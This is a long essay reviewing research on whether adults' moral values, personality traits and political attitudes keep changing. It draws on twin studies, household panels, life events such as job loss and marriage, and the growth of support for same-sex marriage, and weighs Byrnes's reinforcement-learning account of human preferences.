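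Researchers happened to have given the moral foundations questionnaire to American online workers shortly before the pandemic, and they questioned the same people again between March and May 2020. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement of Moral Foundations* reports no effect on these people's moral views, even though few events change so many people's circumstances so suddenly. But a few months is a short time for values to change if adults learn slowly.

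People's answers to specific moral problems vary even over days. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) reports that only one earlier study had directly examined how stable these answers are. In that study, participants judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save others in five imaginary cases, then judged the cases again at least eight days later. Their average answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.66. Hardly anyone's values can have changed that quickly, so a ten-year study using the same five cases would have trouble telling real change from noise.

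Researchers have followed moral change most closely in college. Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the "Culture War"*, used a national study of 3,370 Americans, aged 13 to 17 at the first interview and 23 to 29 at the fourth. They found that higher education made most students' moral concerns more liberal, with more weight on the welfare of others and less on social order. Students also came to believe more strongly that some things are definitely right or wrong, rather than becoming more relativist. The effects were largest among students of the humanities, arts or social sciences, and among graduate students.

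More liberal students may be more likely to choose those subjects, and better-off families both hold more liberal moral views and send more of their children to college. Broćić and Miles could adjust for some of this because the national study's interviewers began before the teenagers reached college age and also questioned a parent of each one. The students' moral concerns changed after early adolescence, so at least some moral learning continues into the late teens and twenties. Broćić and Miles had reason to expect no effect, because Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo had argued that people absorb their moral attitudes early and keep them, while their political attitudes shift with the times. Nobody in the study was over 29, so it can't show whether someone who enrolled at forty would have changed as much.

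## Personality traits and the argument from heritability

Psychologists have tracked personality traits in far more people than they have moral views, and Byrnes relies heavily on traits to argue that people keep learning throughout life. Most researchers measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress) and openness to experience. Traits are less closely related than attitudes or values to what people care about, but researchers have studied them in twins from infancy to old age, which helps to show whether inherited differences continue to influence adults.

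### When traits settle

In the 1990s Robert McCrae and Paul Costa claimed that traits are more or less fixed after thirty. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, explain the analogy with height behind this view. Food affects how tall people grow, and growth spurts change how teenagers rank in height, but biology largely determines growth and adults keep their rank. The rival view is that traits can change at any age, and that adults become steadier because they settle into jobs and relationships that give them the same experiences year after year.

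Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 152 longitudinal studies in 2000. Over a gap of about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later trait scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at thirty, then levelled off at about 0.74 between fifty and seventy. *Personality stability and change*, a 2022 update by Bleidorn and colleagues, covered studies published since 2005 with 178,503 participants and found little evidence that stability increases after 25. The newer result seems to fit the impressionable-years hypothesis better than the older one, which suggests increasing persistence.

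Even if the newer result is right, a correlation that stops rising at 25 doesn't mean people have stopped changing. If trait scores have a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a true stability of 0.80 over seven years, which still allows people's rankings on a trait to change a good deal. Ferguson, whose 2010 meta-analysis Briley and Tucker-Drob discuss, corrected for measurement error and estimated stability at 0.94 between the ages of 28 and 34. That would make rankings nearly fixed, but the usual correction can overestimate measurement error and therefore stability.

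### Averages that keep moving

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels covering 166,971 people from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated the average level of each trait at every age from 15 to 90. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

| Trait | Change from 15 to 90 | Average change per decade |
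|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.10 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.06 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.03 |

These averages change at about the rate Lersch found for attitudes, values and behaviour. Most of the other characteristics Wright and colleagues examined, such as self-esteem and life satisfaction, changed by similar or smaller amounts, although 887 Americans in a separate survey expected personality to change least. To isolate the effect of ageing, Wright and colleagues treated differences between generations as random departures from a common path. A steady trend from one generation to the next could therefore be mistaken for an effect of ageing.

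They also added up the size of every yearly change, regardless of direction, and got 1.91 standard deviations for conscientiousness. That figure probably overstates the change, because random error makes the estimated average vary from one age to the next, and a sum that ignores direction includes all of that variation.

*Open SOEP* (2019) reanalysed the German household panel, the largest of the eight, and reported no significant personality change over twelve years. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because at the average pace in the table conscientiousness would rise by only 0.08 standard deviations in that time. Whether an analysis detects a change that small can depend on the choice of statistical model.

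*Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students through a six-year course. Their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations. Their ranking on the trait also changed, since scores in the first and last years correlated at only 0.50. Average conscientiousness fell by 0.25 standard deviations, although it usually rises at their age. Medical training may have caused these changes, but the reported results include no comparison group, and students may have rated themselves as less conscientious because they were comparing themselves with conscientious classmates.

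### What changes traits in adulthood

Studies of life events have found their most consistent effects in early adulthood. People in a first romantic relationship tend to become more outgoing and emotionally stable, and those who move from school to college or work tend to become more conscientious and less neurotic. The effects of single events are generally small and hard to replicate. Briley and Tucker-Drob also list studies that link trait change to military service, travel abroad, and training in mindfulness or cognitive skills. Each study included steps to rule out the possibility that certain kinds of people had chosen the experience.

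Wright and colleagues describe the evidence that targeted programmes can change traits as promising but early. In their panels, average scores rose or fell by about 0.1 standard deviations within a year at some ages, and they note that people who tried to change their personality have shown shifts of similar size.

One theory of how such change happens is close to the update rule. Briley and Tucker-Drob give Brent Roberts's example of a professor who organises a course better and wins the students' approval. The professor finds the approval satisfying, so keeps doing it and becomes more organised in other parts of life. If this is right, the new habit should last as long as something keeps rewarding it. A trial that tests people on the last day of a programme can measure the gain, but not whether it lasts after they return to ordinary life.

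### Byrnes's argument step by step

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes sets out to reconcile the evidence that genes shape adult personality more than parenting does with his view that people acquire their goals and preferences by reinforcement learning. The two seem to clash because many people associate reinforcement with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, on which whoever controls a child's rewards could shape the adult. His argument has four steps:

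1. Parents affect how children think and behave while they live at home.
2. Those effects fade when the children grow up, so what children learn at home doesn't stick.
3. People are born with different reward functions, and these differences are heritable.
4. Adults try out many ways of living and settle into the ones that their own reward function favours, so they come to resemble their genetic relatives.

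Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that goes with genetic differences. Suppose that genetic differences contribute a variance of 4 to people's scores on some trait, and differences in experience contribute 6. Heritability is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If everyone then goes to similar schools, and differences in experience contribute only 2, heritability rises to 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed. If some new influence instead raises everyone's score by three points, heritability stays the same. A whole population can therefore change a lot in a trait that is highly heritable. Wright and colleagues remark that people have sometimes mistaken moderate heritability for a sign that traits can't change.

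Heritability also doesn't require differences in reward. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that someone born small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people and may therefore learn to be more anxious. Anxiety would then be heritable even if everybody had the same reward function.

The move from step 1 to step 2 has a larger gap. Parents' influence may fade because friends' influence replaces it, and friends' influence may last. Judith Harris, one of two writers Byrnes recommends on the subject, is best known for arguing that children learn how to behave outside the home from their peers. Accents, which Byrnes counts as an exception, fit this pattern. The children of immigrants usually grow up speaking like their classmates and keep that accent for life, so something they learned in childhood has lasted even though their parents' influence faded.

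Step 4 has a competitor too. *Keith Hayes' Experience-Producing Drives* (Bouchard and Johnson, 2020) revives a theory that the psychologist Keith Hayes published in 1962. Hayes proposed that people inherit tendencies to seek out certain activities and become who they are through the experiences that follow. A child drawn to books reads more, learns more, and ends up among other readers, which strengthens the original interest. Hayes thought that learning and choice need not have much to do with pleasure or expected reward. He also thought that many of these drives appear when they are useful for learning and weaken once the learning is done.

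On Hayes's account, identical twins raised apart could follow the same drives into similar friendships and jobs at nineteen, stop learning at twenty-five, and still resemble each other at sixty. Their personalities would be highly heritable, although neither had learned anything new for thirty-five years. So the heritability of adult personality is not evidence that adults are still learning. To find out whether they are, researchers have to examine how genetic influence changes with age and whether relatives who share genes change in the same ways.

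### Twins and traits

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, researchers infer that genes influence it. In the simplest version of this method, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.7 and fraternal twins at 0.5, heritability is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4. Genes then explain 0.4 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.7. The other 0.3 comes from the shared environment, the non-genetic influences that make children raised together alike. The remaining 0.3 of the variation in the trait comes from the unique environment, which includes experiences the twins don't share and measurement error.

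The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the traits being studied. It also counts as genetic the effects of experiences that people seek out because of inherited tastes, so it can't separate a direct genetic effect from the process Hayes described.

Researchers can apply the same reasoning over time by checking how well one twin's score predicts the other twin's score years later. This divides the stability of a trait into two parts:

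stability = √h₁ × r(A) × √h₂ + √e₁ × r(E) × √e₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heritability at the two ages, e₁ and e₂ are the corresponding shares for the environment, and r(A) and r(E) measure how far the same genetic and environmental influences act at both ages. In an example from Briley and Tucker-Drob, a trait has a stability of 0.6, a heritability of 0.5 at both ages, and an r(A) of 0.8. Genes then contribute √0.5 × 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.4 to its stability, and the environment contributes the other 0.2.

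Briley and Tucker-Drob pooled 24 studies of 21,057 pairs of twins and other siblings, from infancy to old age. They ignored the shared environment because earlier research had rarely found that it affects personality, a finding that supports Byrnes's claim that parenting leaves little trace on adult traits. The next table gives values from their fitted curves for two measurements about five and a half years apart. They fitted each curve separately, so the parts don't add up exactly.

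| Age at first measurement | Stability | Genetic part | Environmental part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Genes account for more than half of the stability at every age in the table, but the increase in stability after age ten comes from the environment. This counts against the analogy with height, which predicts that traits settle because genetic influences do. The results also count to some extent against a simple reading of Byrnes, in which adults gradually drift towards what suits their inherited reward functions. Genes should then explain more of the differences between people as they get older, but heritability fell from nearly 0.7 around birth to a little under 0.6 at fifteen and 0.47 at thirty. Byrnes claims only that inherited reward is a major reason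 for the heritability of adult traits, and 0.47 is high enough for that. But experience seems to increase the differences between people at least as fast as their genes move them towards what suits them.

The environmental part of stability could grow because adults' circumstances become steadier or because early experiences have permanent effects. Twin studies of traits can't distinguish these two explanations any better than panel studies of attitudes can.

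### Twins and political attitudes

The evidence on upbringing is quite different for attitudes. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* (Hatemi and Verhulst, 2015) used two groups of Australian twins and their siblings. The older group had 7,610 members, aged 19 to 78 in 1980, of whom 5,904 took part again about ten years later. The younger group first took part at ages 16 to 19, and 300 pairs of twins took part again about ten years later.

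Over the decade, the older group's views on matters such as abortion and divorce had a stability of 0.82, and their religious attitudes 0.84, after allowing for measurement error. These figures are slightly higher than those for the group's personality traits, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.80. Almost half of the group had changed marital status, had children, or changed their job or education, so unchanged circumstances alone don't explain their stable attitudes. The younger group's social attitudes had a stability of only 0.52. The impressionable-years hypothesis predicts this lower stability, but the younger group answered different questions at the two interviews, which probably lowered the figure.

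The differences between people in the second round of answers divide as follows, with Hatemi and Verhulst's variances converted to percentages of the total.

| Attitudes | Genes | Shared environment | Unique environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, older group | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Social, older group | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Social, younger group | 41% | 24% | 35% |

In the older group, whose average age was over forty, the shared environment still explained about a third of the differences in religious and social attitudes. This is a serious problem for step 2 of Byrnes's argument if it is meant to cover values. The influence of a home, church or neighbourhood seems to fade for extraversion but not for beliefs about abortion or the Sabbath.

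Some of that third may be an artefact. People tend to marry those who share their politics and religion. Fraternal twins whose parents are alike in this way share more than the usual half of the relevant genes, and twin studies wrongly attribute the extra similarity to upbringing. Twins who live near each other may also keep sharing a church and friends, so they could still be learning the same things as adults. The childhood home could matter in either case, but in the second its influence would last because the twins' surroundings stayed the same.

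Hatemi and Verhulst then removed everything the 1980 answers could predict, which left roughly the change over the decade. Almost none of this remainder came from the shared environment. About a quarter of the original genetic variance remained for both religious and social attitudes, which means identical twins' views had changed in more similar ways than fraternal twins' views had.

The result bears on the twins who stop learning at twenty-five, because if adults' attitudes had set, identical twins would have no changes in common. Byrnes would expect this result if inherited tastes were still changing people's attitudes in their thirties and forties. But there are less interesting explanations. The 1980 questionnaire must have measured inherited leanings imperfectly, and whatever it missed would look like new genetic influence ten years later. Some of the group were only 19 in 1980, and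 identical twins may talk to each other more and so change together. Hatemi and Verhulst also speculate that genes may act differently at different stages of life. The largest part of the change came from the unique environment, which includes individual experience and any remaining error in the answers.

### Whether attitudes follow personality

Many political scientists assume that personality shapes political attitudes. If so, evidence that adults' traits keep changing would be indirect evidence that their political values do too. Hatemi and Verhulst tested this assumption by checking whether people whose traits changed over ten years also changed their attitudes.

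They found very little connection. In the older group they concentrated on psychoticism, Hans Eysenck's term for a mix of tough-mindedness, impulsiveness and risk-taking, because earlier research had linked it most closely to attitudes. A one-standard-deviation rise in psychoticism went with a shift of only about 0.07 standard deviations towards conservative views on religious and social questions. If the link were causal, the group should have become less conservative as its average psychoticism fell, but it became slightly more conservative. In the younger group, changes in openness to experience, the trait researchers most often link to liberal views, had no significant effect on social attitudes.

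Hatemi and Verhulst conclude that traits and attitudes share some genetic influences from early in life and then develop separately. With only two interviews, they could have missed an effect that came and went within the decade, and they couldn't test some pairings, such as neuroticism with economic views. Still, the result limits what we can learn about values from research on traits. The average fall in neuroticism between ages 15 and 90 is good evidence that people become calmer but, given these findings, little reason to expect that their views on religion or abortion change too.

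## Marriage, job loss and retirement

Changes in personality are a poor guide to changes in political views, so researchers have to measure directly how life events affect those views. Within weeks of marrying, losing a job or retiring, people have a different routine and spend time with different people. If adults keep the same values only because their lives stay the same, such events should change those values.

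Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, points out that the settled dispositions model and the life course adaption model both predict little change in adults. On his reading, the life course adaption model predicts this because most adults keep the same spouse, colleagues and sources of news. Researchers therefore can't use the amount of change to decide between the models, whether they stress that it is small, as Kiley and Vaisey did, or that it exists, as Lersch did. Keskintürk looked instead at the years when people's circumstances changed.

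He used four household panels, one German, one Swiss and two British, which ran for 11 to 36 years. People answered about seven times on average. He combined their answers into 40 outcomes, including views on redistribution, immigration, gender roles and trust in other people, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The six events were a first marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement.

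### How the comparison works

*A Guide to Causal Inference in Life-Event Studies* addresses the problem that researchers can't assign marriages or redundancies at random. Comparing people's views before and after a wedding doesn't isolate its effect, because an election or a recession may have changed views across the whole country in the meantime. Married and single people may also have differed before anyone married, so comparing the two groups isn't enough either.

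The difference-in-differences method compares the change among people who marry with the change among similar people who stay single. Suppose a panel survey asks about immigration in 2010 and 2012. The average score of people who marry in 2011 rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while that of similar people who are still single in 2012 rises from 0.44 to 0.49. The 0.06 gap between the groups in 2010 doesn't affect the estimate, which uses only the changes. The newlyweds rose by 0.06 and the others by 0.05, so the estimated effect of marrying is 0.01, and the other 0.05 is due to whatever affected both groups.

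People who were already married in 2010 would make a bad comparison group, because marriage may still be changing them. If each year of marriage adds 0.01, they would have risen by 0.07 over the two years, and subtracting that from the newlyweds' 0.06 would give −0.01, the opposite direction to marriage's real effect. Keskintürk therefore used an estimator by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, which compares the people who marry in a given year only with people who haven't yet married. He also weighted the comparison group to resemble the newlyweds in sex, age, birth cohort, education and migration background. The method still assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had married, so its estimate would be misleading if people who are already turning conservative are more likely to marry.

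### The exceptions after a first job

People's answers changed enough to leave plenty for the six events to explain. Keskintürk fitted a trend to each person's answers to each question. The median shift was 0.14, and a third of the trends were steeper than 0.25. Some of this change is error, but the events explained very little of the rest.

His 240 estimates, covering 40 outcomes for each of six events, had a median size of 0.01. On a question with five possible answers, that is equivalent to one person in 25 moving by one answer. Forty-three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 12, so some of the effects are probably real. But the significant estimates had a median size of only 0.03, and only seven of the 240 exceeded 0.05.

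Most of the larger effects followed a first job. Attitudes to immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10, generally in a conservative direction, and people became less trusting. Keskintürk divided people into three groups by how interested they said they were in politics. The table gives the size of each group's shift after starting work.

| Question | Low interest | Middle interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|---|
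| Chances for foreigners | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Trust in others | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Keskintürk thinks that people who follow politics interpret their own experiences through the side they already support, so a new job does little to change their views on immigration. Another explanation, based on the running tally, is that someone who has argued about immigration for years has far more past experience for a few months at work to outweigh than someone who has never thought about it.

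The changes also varied with the age at which people started work. Among those who started unusually early, before about 21, trust changed by 0.23 and views on trade unions by 0.20. People who started late showed no similar pattern. This fits the impressionable-years hypothesis, but people usually take different jobs at 17 than at 26, and Keskintürk warns that the early starters may have been changing because they were growing up rather than because they had started work.

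### Losing a job

Studies of unemployment have found larger effects, mostly on a narrower set of opinions. Yotam Margalit's *Explaining social policy preferences* (2013) followed a national sample of Americans over four years spanning the 2008 financial crisis. People who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending. The shift was larger among Republicans, and Democrats' higher initial support did not fully explain the difference. The shift faded as people's employment improved.

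This is an exception to Sears's finding that self-interest hardly affects policy opinions, but it need not involve a change in values. A woman who wants higher unemployment benefits while she is out of work, and stops wanting them when she finds a job, may have cared about the same things throughout. A value she had learned through reward would also be unlikely to change that much and return that quickly unless her learning rate was high, and there is no sign of that in the long panels.

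*COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, 2024) reports that at the start of the pandemic, workers in Germany temporarily became more supportive of the state guaranteeing the unemployed a decent standard of living. Support rose more among those who lost their jobs. The views of people kept on through job retention schemes changed no more than those of people who worked as usual.

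In the Netherlands the effect lasted longer. Naumann, Buß and Bähr (2016), in *How unemployment experience affects support for the welfare state*, used a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2013 and found that people who lost a job became more supportive of unemployment benefits and remained so after finding new work. Their opinions on health care and pensions didn't change. This suggests that they had learned about the risk of unemployment rather than become more concerned for the poor. It may also explain why the change lasted, since people who find new work still know they could lose it.

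These results are compatible with Keskintürk's small effects. He counted anyone who had become unemployed as affected in every later year, so a brief rise like the American one would largely disappear from his averages. His conclusions held when he checked shorter periods of five and ten years after each event, but most of his 40 outcomes also had little to do with unemployment benefits.

Two recent preprints find that the effect of unemployment depends on age. *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* uses the same Dutch panel, now extended to 2025, and reports that unemployment raises support for redistribution in early adulthood but not later. The analysis accounts for each person's existing trend, so it doesn't attribute changes that began before the job loss to the job loss itself. *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment* uses a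 Swiss panel from 2002 to 2023. Unemployment in youth reduced people's trust for a long time, and reduced it more if they were out of work repeatedly or for longer. Unemployment in mid-life had no lasting effect on trust.

A running tally predicts much of this difference. For someone who begins work at 18, a year without a job at 20 is one of three years in the labour market, and at 45 it is one of 28. The later year should therefore count about a ninth as much, and a panel large enough to detect the effect at 20 could easily miss it at 45. The lasting loss of trust fits the tally less well, since good years afterwards should dilute the bad one. The loss would last if the learning rate fell sharply after youth, or if early unemployment led to a run of worse jobs that added more bad experience.

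A recession can also have a lasting effect on people who keep their jobs. Hansen and Stutzer (2021), in *Experiencing Booms and Busts in the Welfare State and Support for Redistribution*, compared Europeans who had lived through different economic conditions between the ages of 18 and 25. Those who had seen high unemployment when unemployment benefits were low were more in favour of redistribution later in life and placed themselves further to the left.

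### Income over thirty years

Richer people are more conservative on economic issues in almost any one-time survey. But in panels that follow the same people for a few years, views hardly change when income does. An obvious explanation is that family background determines both income and politics, and that income itself has no effect.

In *Long-term income trajectories and the evolution of political attitudes* (2023), Helgason and Rehm studied core political values, meaning lasting attitudes to general principles such as equality. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which covers 1991 to 2008. No one was in the panel for more than about sixteen years, so they pieced together the whole life course by combining overlapping periods from the lives of people of different ages.

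At 16, people who would later have high incomes already differed in their views from people who would later have low incomes by about a third of a standard deviation, so background matters. But the gap kept widening until about 45, when it reached two-thirds. People who started poor and became rich began with the same views as those who stayed poor, then became markedly more conservative and ended up close to people who had always had middling incomes. People who became poor moved the other way and also ended up near the middle.

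Views that keep changing until 45 are hard to reconcile with a window that closes at 25. The views of people whose incomes changed also help show how people learn. If they updated once a year with a learning rate of 0.1, they would cover 88% of the distance to their new surroundings in twenty years and end up almost like people who had always been rich. If they kept a running tally instead, they would get roughly halfway, because their early years would still count in full. Helgason and Rehm conclude that learning explains the pattern better than four rival explanations, including short-sighted self-interest and socialisation.

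The widening gap between the always rich and the always poor might not mean that what they care about has changed. Helgason and Rehm suggest that people may adjust to those around them, or that they gradually learn what their lifetime income will be and come to want policies that suit it. In the second case, only a belief about their own prospects has changed. People who were becoming more conservative for other reasons may also have chosen better-paid careers.

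Slow learning of this kind would be hard to detect in Keskintürk's study. People who became rich and people who stayed poor started level at 16, and by 45 they were about a third of a standard deviation apart. The gap grew by an average of 0.011 standard deviations a year, or less than 0.05 in four years. Keskintürk could typically follow people for only three to five years after an event. If the standard deviation of answers is a quarter of the scale, he would estimate a four-year change of about 0.01 of the scale, the same as the median he found.

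Research on social class also gives different results over short and long periods. Langsæther, Evans and O'Grady (2021), in *Explaining the Relationship Between Class Position and Political Preferences*, found that British people who moved up a class became slightly more conservative on economic matters, but their party, their sense of which class they belonged to and their views on other issues didn't change. The shift was much smaller than the existing difference between classes, which Langsæther and colleagues attribute mainly to early life and long socialisation. *Class experiences and the long-term evolution of economic values* measures people's accumulated class experience over an entire working life, and reports that it is strongly associated with how their economic values develop.

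O'Grady (2017), in *How do Economic Circumstances Determine Preferences?*, proposes that only large economic changes give people enough information and motivation to reconsider their preferences, and finds support for this in Swiss data. On his account, early family influences and first experiences of work set most of a person's preferences. Many small economic changes would then have no combined effect, whereas under the gradual drift that Helgason and Rehm describe, they would add up to a considerable one.

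### What the small effects rule out

Under the update rule, Keskintürk's small effects have two possible explanations. Suppose marriage put someone among people who rewarded views half the scale away from her own. With a learning rate of 0.1 a year, she would move 0.17 of the scale in four years. Keskintürk's typical effect of 0.01 could mean that her learning rate is only about 0.005. It could equally mean that her learning rate is 0.1 and marriage shifted the rewarded view by only 0.03.

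The second possibility is quite likely for many of these events. People tend to marry those who share their politics, and a retired teacher may go on discussing the news with the same friends as before. An event that does change the rewards may not change them in the same direction for everyone. Some of the Bennington women married conservatives, for example, and others married liberals. If both groups were learning from their husbands, the average effect of marriage could be zero even though every wife's views had changed. Keskintürk acknowledges that opposite changes cancel out in his method. To detect them, a researcher would have to compare people whose spouses hold different views.

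His result also doesn't cover sympathy for parties or voting, which he left out because the parties themselves change over the years. Voorpostel, Kuhn and Monsch (2020) describe earlier work on the Swiss panel in which people who separated from a partner became more likely to support the populist right. Separation could have that effect without changing people's answers about immigration, if it mostly made them angrier with the established parties.

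Life events can affect a person's life satisfaction, interest in politics and personality without changing their views on issues such as taxes. *Unemployment, Trust in Government, and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Bauer 2018) included life satisfaction as a check alongside the political outcomes it tested, because unemployment's effect on life satisfaction is well established. Azzollini cites German research by Emmenegger and colleagues in which unemployment during youth reduced people's interest in politics and made them less likely to vote. Some events are also associated with small changes in personality, such as a slight increase in conscientiousness.

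Generosity is a more direct measure of caring about others than views on taxes are. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences*, had 4,282 Dutch adults make choices about real money and matched the participants to official records of marriages, divorces and births. People who had married in the past year behaved more generously than others but didn't describe themselves as more altruistic. Those who had married in the two years before that were no more generous than others, and neither divorce nor a first child had any effect on generosity. The study compared different people, so newlyweds may have been more generous before they married, and with so many combinations of events and measures, one or two positive results could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is short-lived, like the rise in risk aversion that Görlitz and Tamm found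 among German parents around the birth of a first child, which wore off after a few years.

Parenthood also shows that political questionnaires can miss large changes in what people care about. Most new parents come to care intensely about their child, but in Keskintürk's study their views on redistribution, immigration and trust hardly changed.

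## How support for same-sex marriage grew

Marriage, job loss and retirement hardly change most adults' political views, but Americans' views on same-sex marriage changed substantially. In the General Social Survey, the share of adults who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 attitude questions that the survey had repeated over at least ten years and found that responses to this one had changed the most. The median change between a question's first and last appearance was 5.4 percentage points.

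Gallup's polls show the same rise, followed by a recent fall. Gallup found 27% support in 1996, according to Newsday. Support peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and had dropped to 65% by May 2026, according to Gayety's *Support for same-sex marriage and transgender rights has declined*. The share of Americans who call gay and lesbian relationships morally acceptable was 62%, the lowest since 2016.

The rise in support for same-sex marriage is evidence for Byrnes's argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* only if adults who once opposed it changed their minds, so researchers first have to separate out the effect of cohort replacement.

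### Splitting the trend in two

Suppose a country has two adult generations of equal size. Twenty years later, the older one has died and a new one has grown up. The table shows the share of each generation that supports some policy.

| | Oldest generation | Middle generation | Newest generation | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10% | 30% | Not yet adults | 20% |
| Year 20 | Dead | 50% | 70% | 60% |

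The national average rises by 40 points. Half of the rise is change within a cohort, as the middle generation becomes 20 points more supportive. The other half comes from cohort replacement, because the adult population shifts by one generation and, at any one date, each generation is 20 points more supportive than the one before it.

With real surveys, researchers fit an equation that predicts support from the survey year and the person's year of birth. They estimate change within cohorts by multiplying the coefficient for survey year by the length of the period, and change from cohort replacement by multiplying the coefficient for birth year by the rise in the average birth year. Kranjac and Wagmiller used this method in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (2021) to study a General Social Survey question on whether sex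 between two adults of the same sex is wrong. They chose this question because the survey has asked it since 1973, fifteen years longer than the marriage question.

Between 2002 and 2018, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by 1.31 points a year among people born in the same year, or 21.0 points over the 16 years. The share was also 0.56 points higher for each later year of birth, and the average birth year rose by about 14.6 years, which adds 8.2 points. The total of 29.2 points is slightly more than the observed rise of 26.6 because straight lines don't fit the data perfectly.

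| Period | Total change (points) | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Before 1991 the national figure barely changed because two trends cancelled out. More accepting generations were replacing less accepting ones, while people already in the population became more hostile. Dawn Baunach analysed the marriage question itself from 1988 to 2006, and Rosenfeld reports that she attributed less than half of the change to generational replacement.

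The method overstates how many people changed their minds. In the example, nobody in the newest generation did, and the middle generation's 20-point rise adds only 10 points to the national average because that generation is half the population. The equation still assigns 20 points to change within cohorts, because it assumes that the newest generation would have been at 50% if the times hadn't changed. Roughly a quarter of American adults in 2018 had been under 18 in 2002. If a quarter of the 21 points is due to them, people who changed their minds as adults account for about 16 of the 26.6 points, which is still more than half.

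### Most other questions

Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo's *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?* (2016) used the same kind of split to test two theories of culture (abstract reproduced in New Savanna's *Is cultural change driven by your peers or, in effect, your death*, 2018). If people keep adjusting to those around them, opinion should change mainly through period effects, which reach every generation at once. If people acquire lasting dispositions early, it should change mainly through cohort effects. According to a summary by ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, cohort effects were larger than period effects for most of 164 topics between 1972 and 2014.

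In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) found much the same across 283 General Social Survey questions about behaviour and opinion. Differences between cohorts were larger than differences within them on 69% of the questions. The two were equal on same-sex marriage, while differences between cohorts were larger on the morality of same-sex relations.

Hout's result is compatible with Kranjac and Wagmiller's because he measured something different. He estimated how much knowing a person's birth year improves a prediction of her answer when the survey year is already known, and how much knowing the survey year improves it when the birth year is already known. On Kranjac and Wagmiller's coefficients, two people born fifty years apart differ by about 28 points, more than the 21 points that any cohort moved in sixteen years. Birth year can therefore predict very well who supports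 same-sex marriage while contributing less than half of the rise.

The growth in support for same-sex marriage is a poor example of how opinion usually changes. It was the largest of 483 changes, so more adults changed their minds about it than would on a typical question. But one case is enough to show that adults can change this much.

### Following the same people

Rosenfeld plotted the share of each generation who said that same-sex relations were always wrong. Until about 1990, every generation was growing more hostile. Around 1992, the Silent Generation (aged about 60 on average), the baby boomers (about 40) and Generation X (about 20) all started to become less hostile, and this continued almost every year after. Aging can't explain a reversal that happened among 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds at the same time. The reversal is also evidence against the idea that only young people were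 still open to change.

But each survey had different respondents. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) followed 1,378 Americans who answered the same question in 2008, 2014 and 2016. They could support marriage, support only civil unions or oppose any legal recognition. Between one interview and the next, 16% to 29% changed their answer, mostly to a more supportive one, and support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points. Some of the changed answers must have been careless, but carelessness alone wouldn't move the average.

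Lee and Mutz found that age made no detectable difference to how much people's views changed, and neither did sex, race, education, region or marital status. Everyone in the panel was at least 25 by 2016, so these were changes in adults, many of them well past the impressionable years.

Pew's polls by generation show how much the comparison of old and young depends on the yardstick. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that support among the Silent Generation rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013, and among Millennials from 51% to 70%. If everyone was heading for 100%, the older group covered 17% of the remaining distance and the younger group 39%, which looks like a steep fall in openness with age. Measured in odds, the two moved equally, since the ratio of supporters to everyone else grew 2.2-fold in both. Lee and Mutz's statistical model works in odds, which may be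 part of the reason why they found no effect of age. There is no obvious way to decide which yardstick better reflects how much a person has learned. (Many Millennials also turned 18 during that decade, so part of their rise isn't a change of mind.)

In the study of 46,510 Americans described earlier, by Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), people over sixty often changed their views more than younger people did. This is unsurprising under the update rule, because each experience moves a person further when her view is further from what her surroundings now reward, and the older group began further away. If older people's learning rates were close to 0, they would have moved little despite the extra distance.

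### Old concerns and new conclusions

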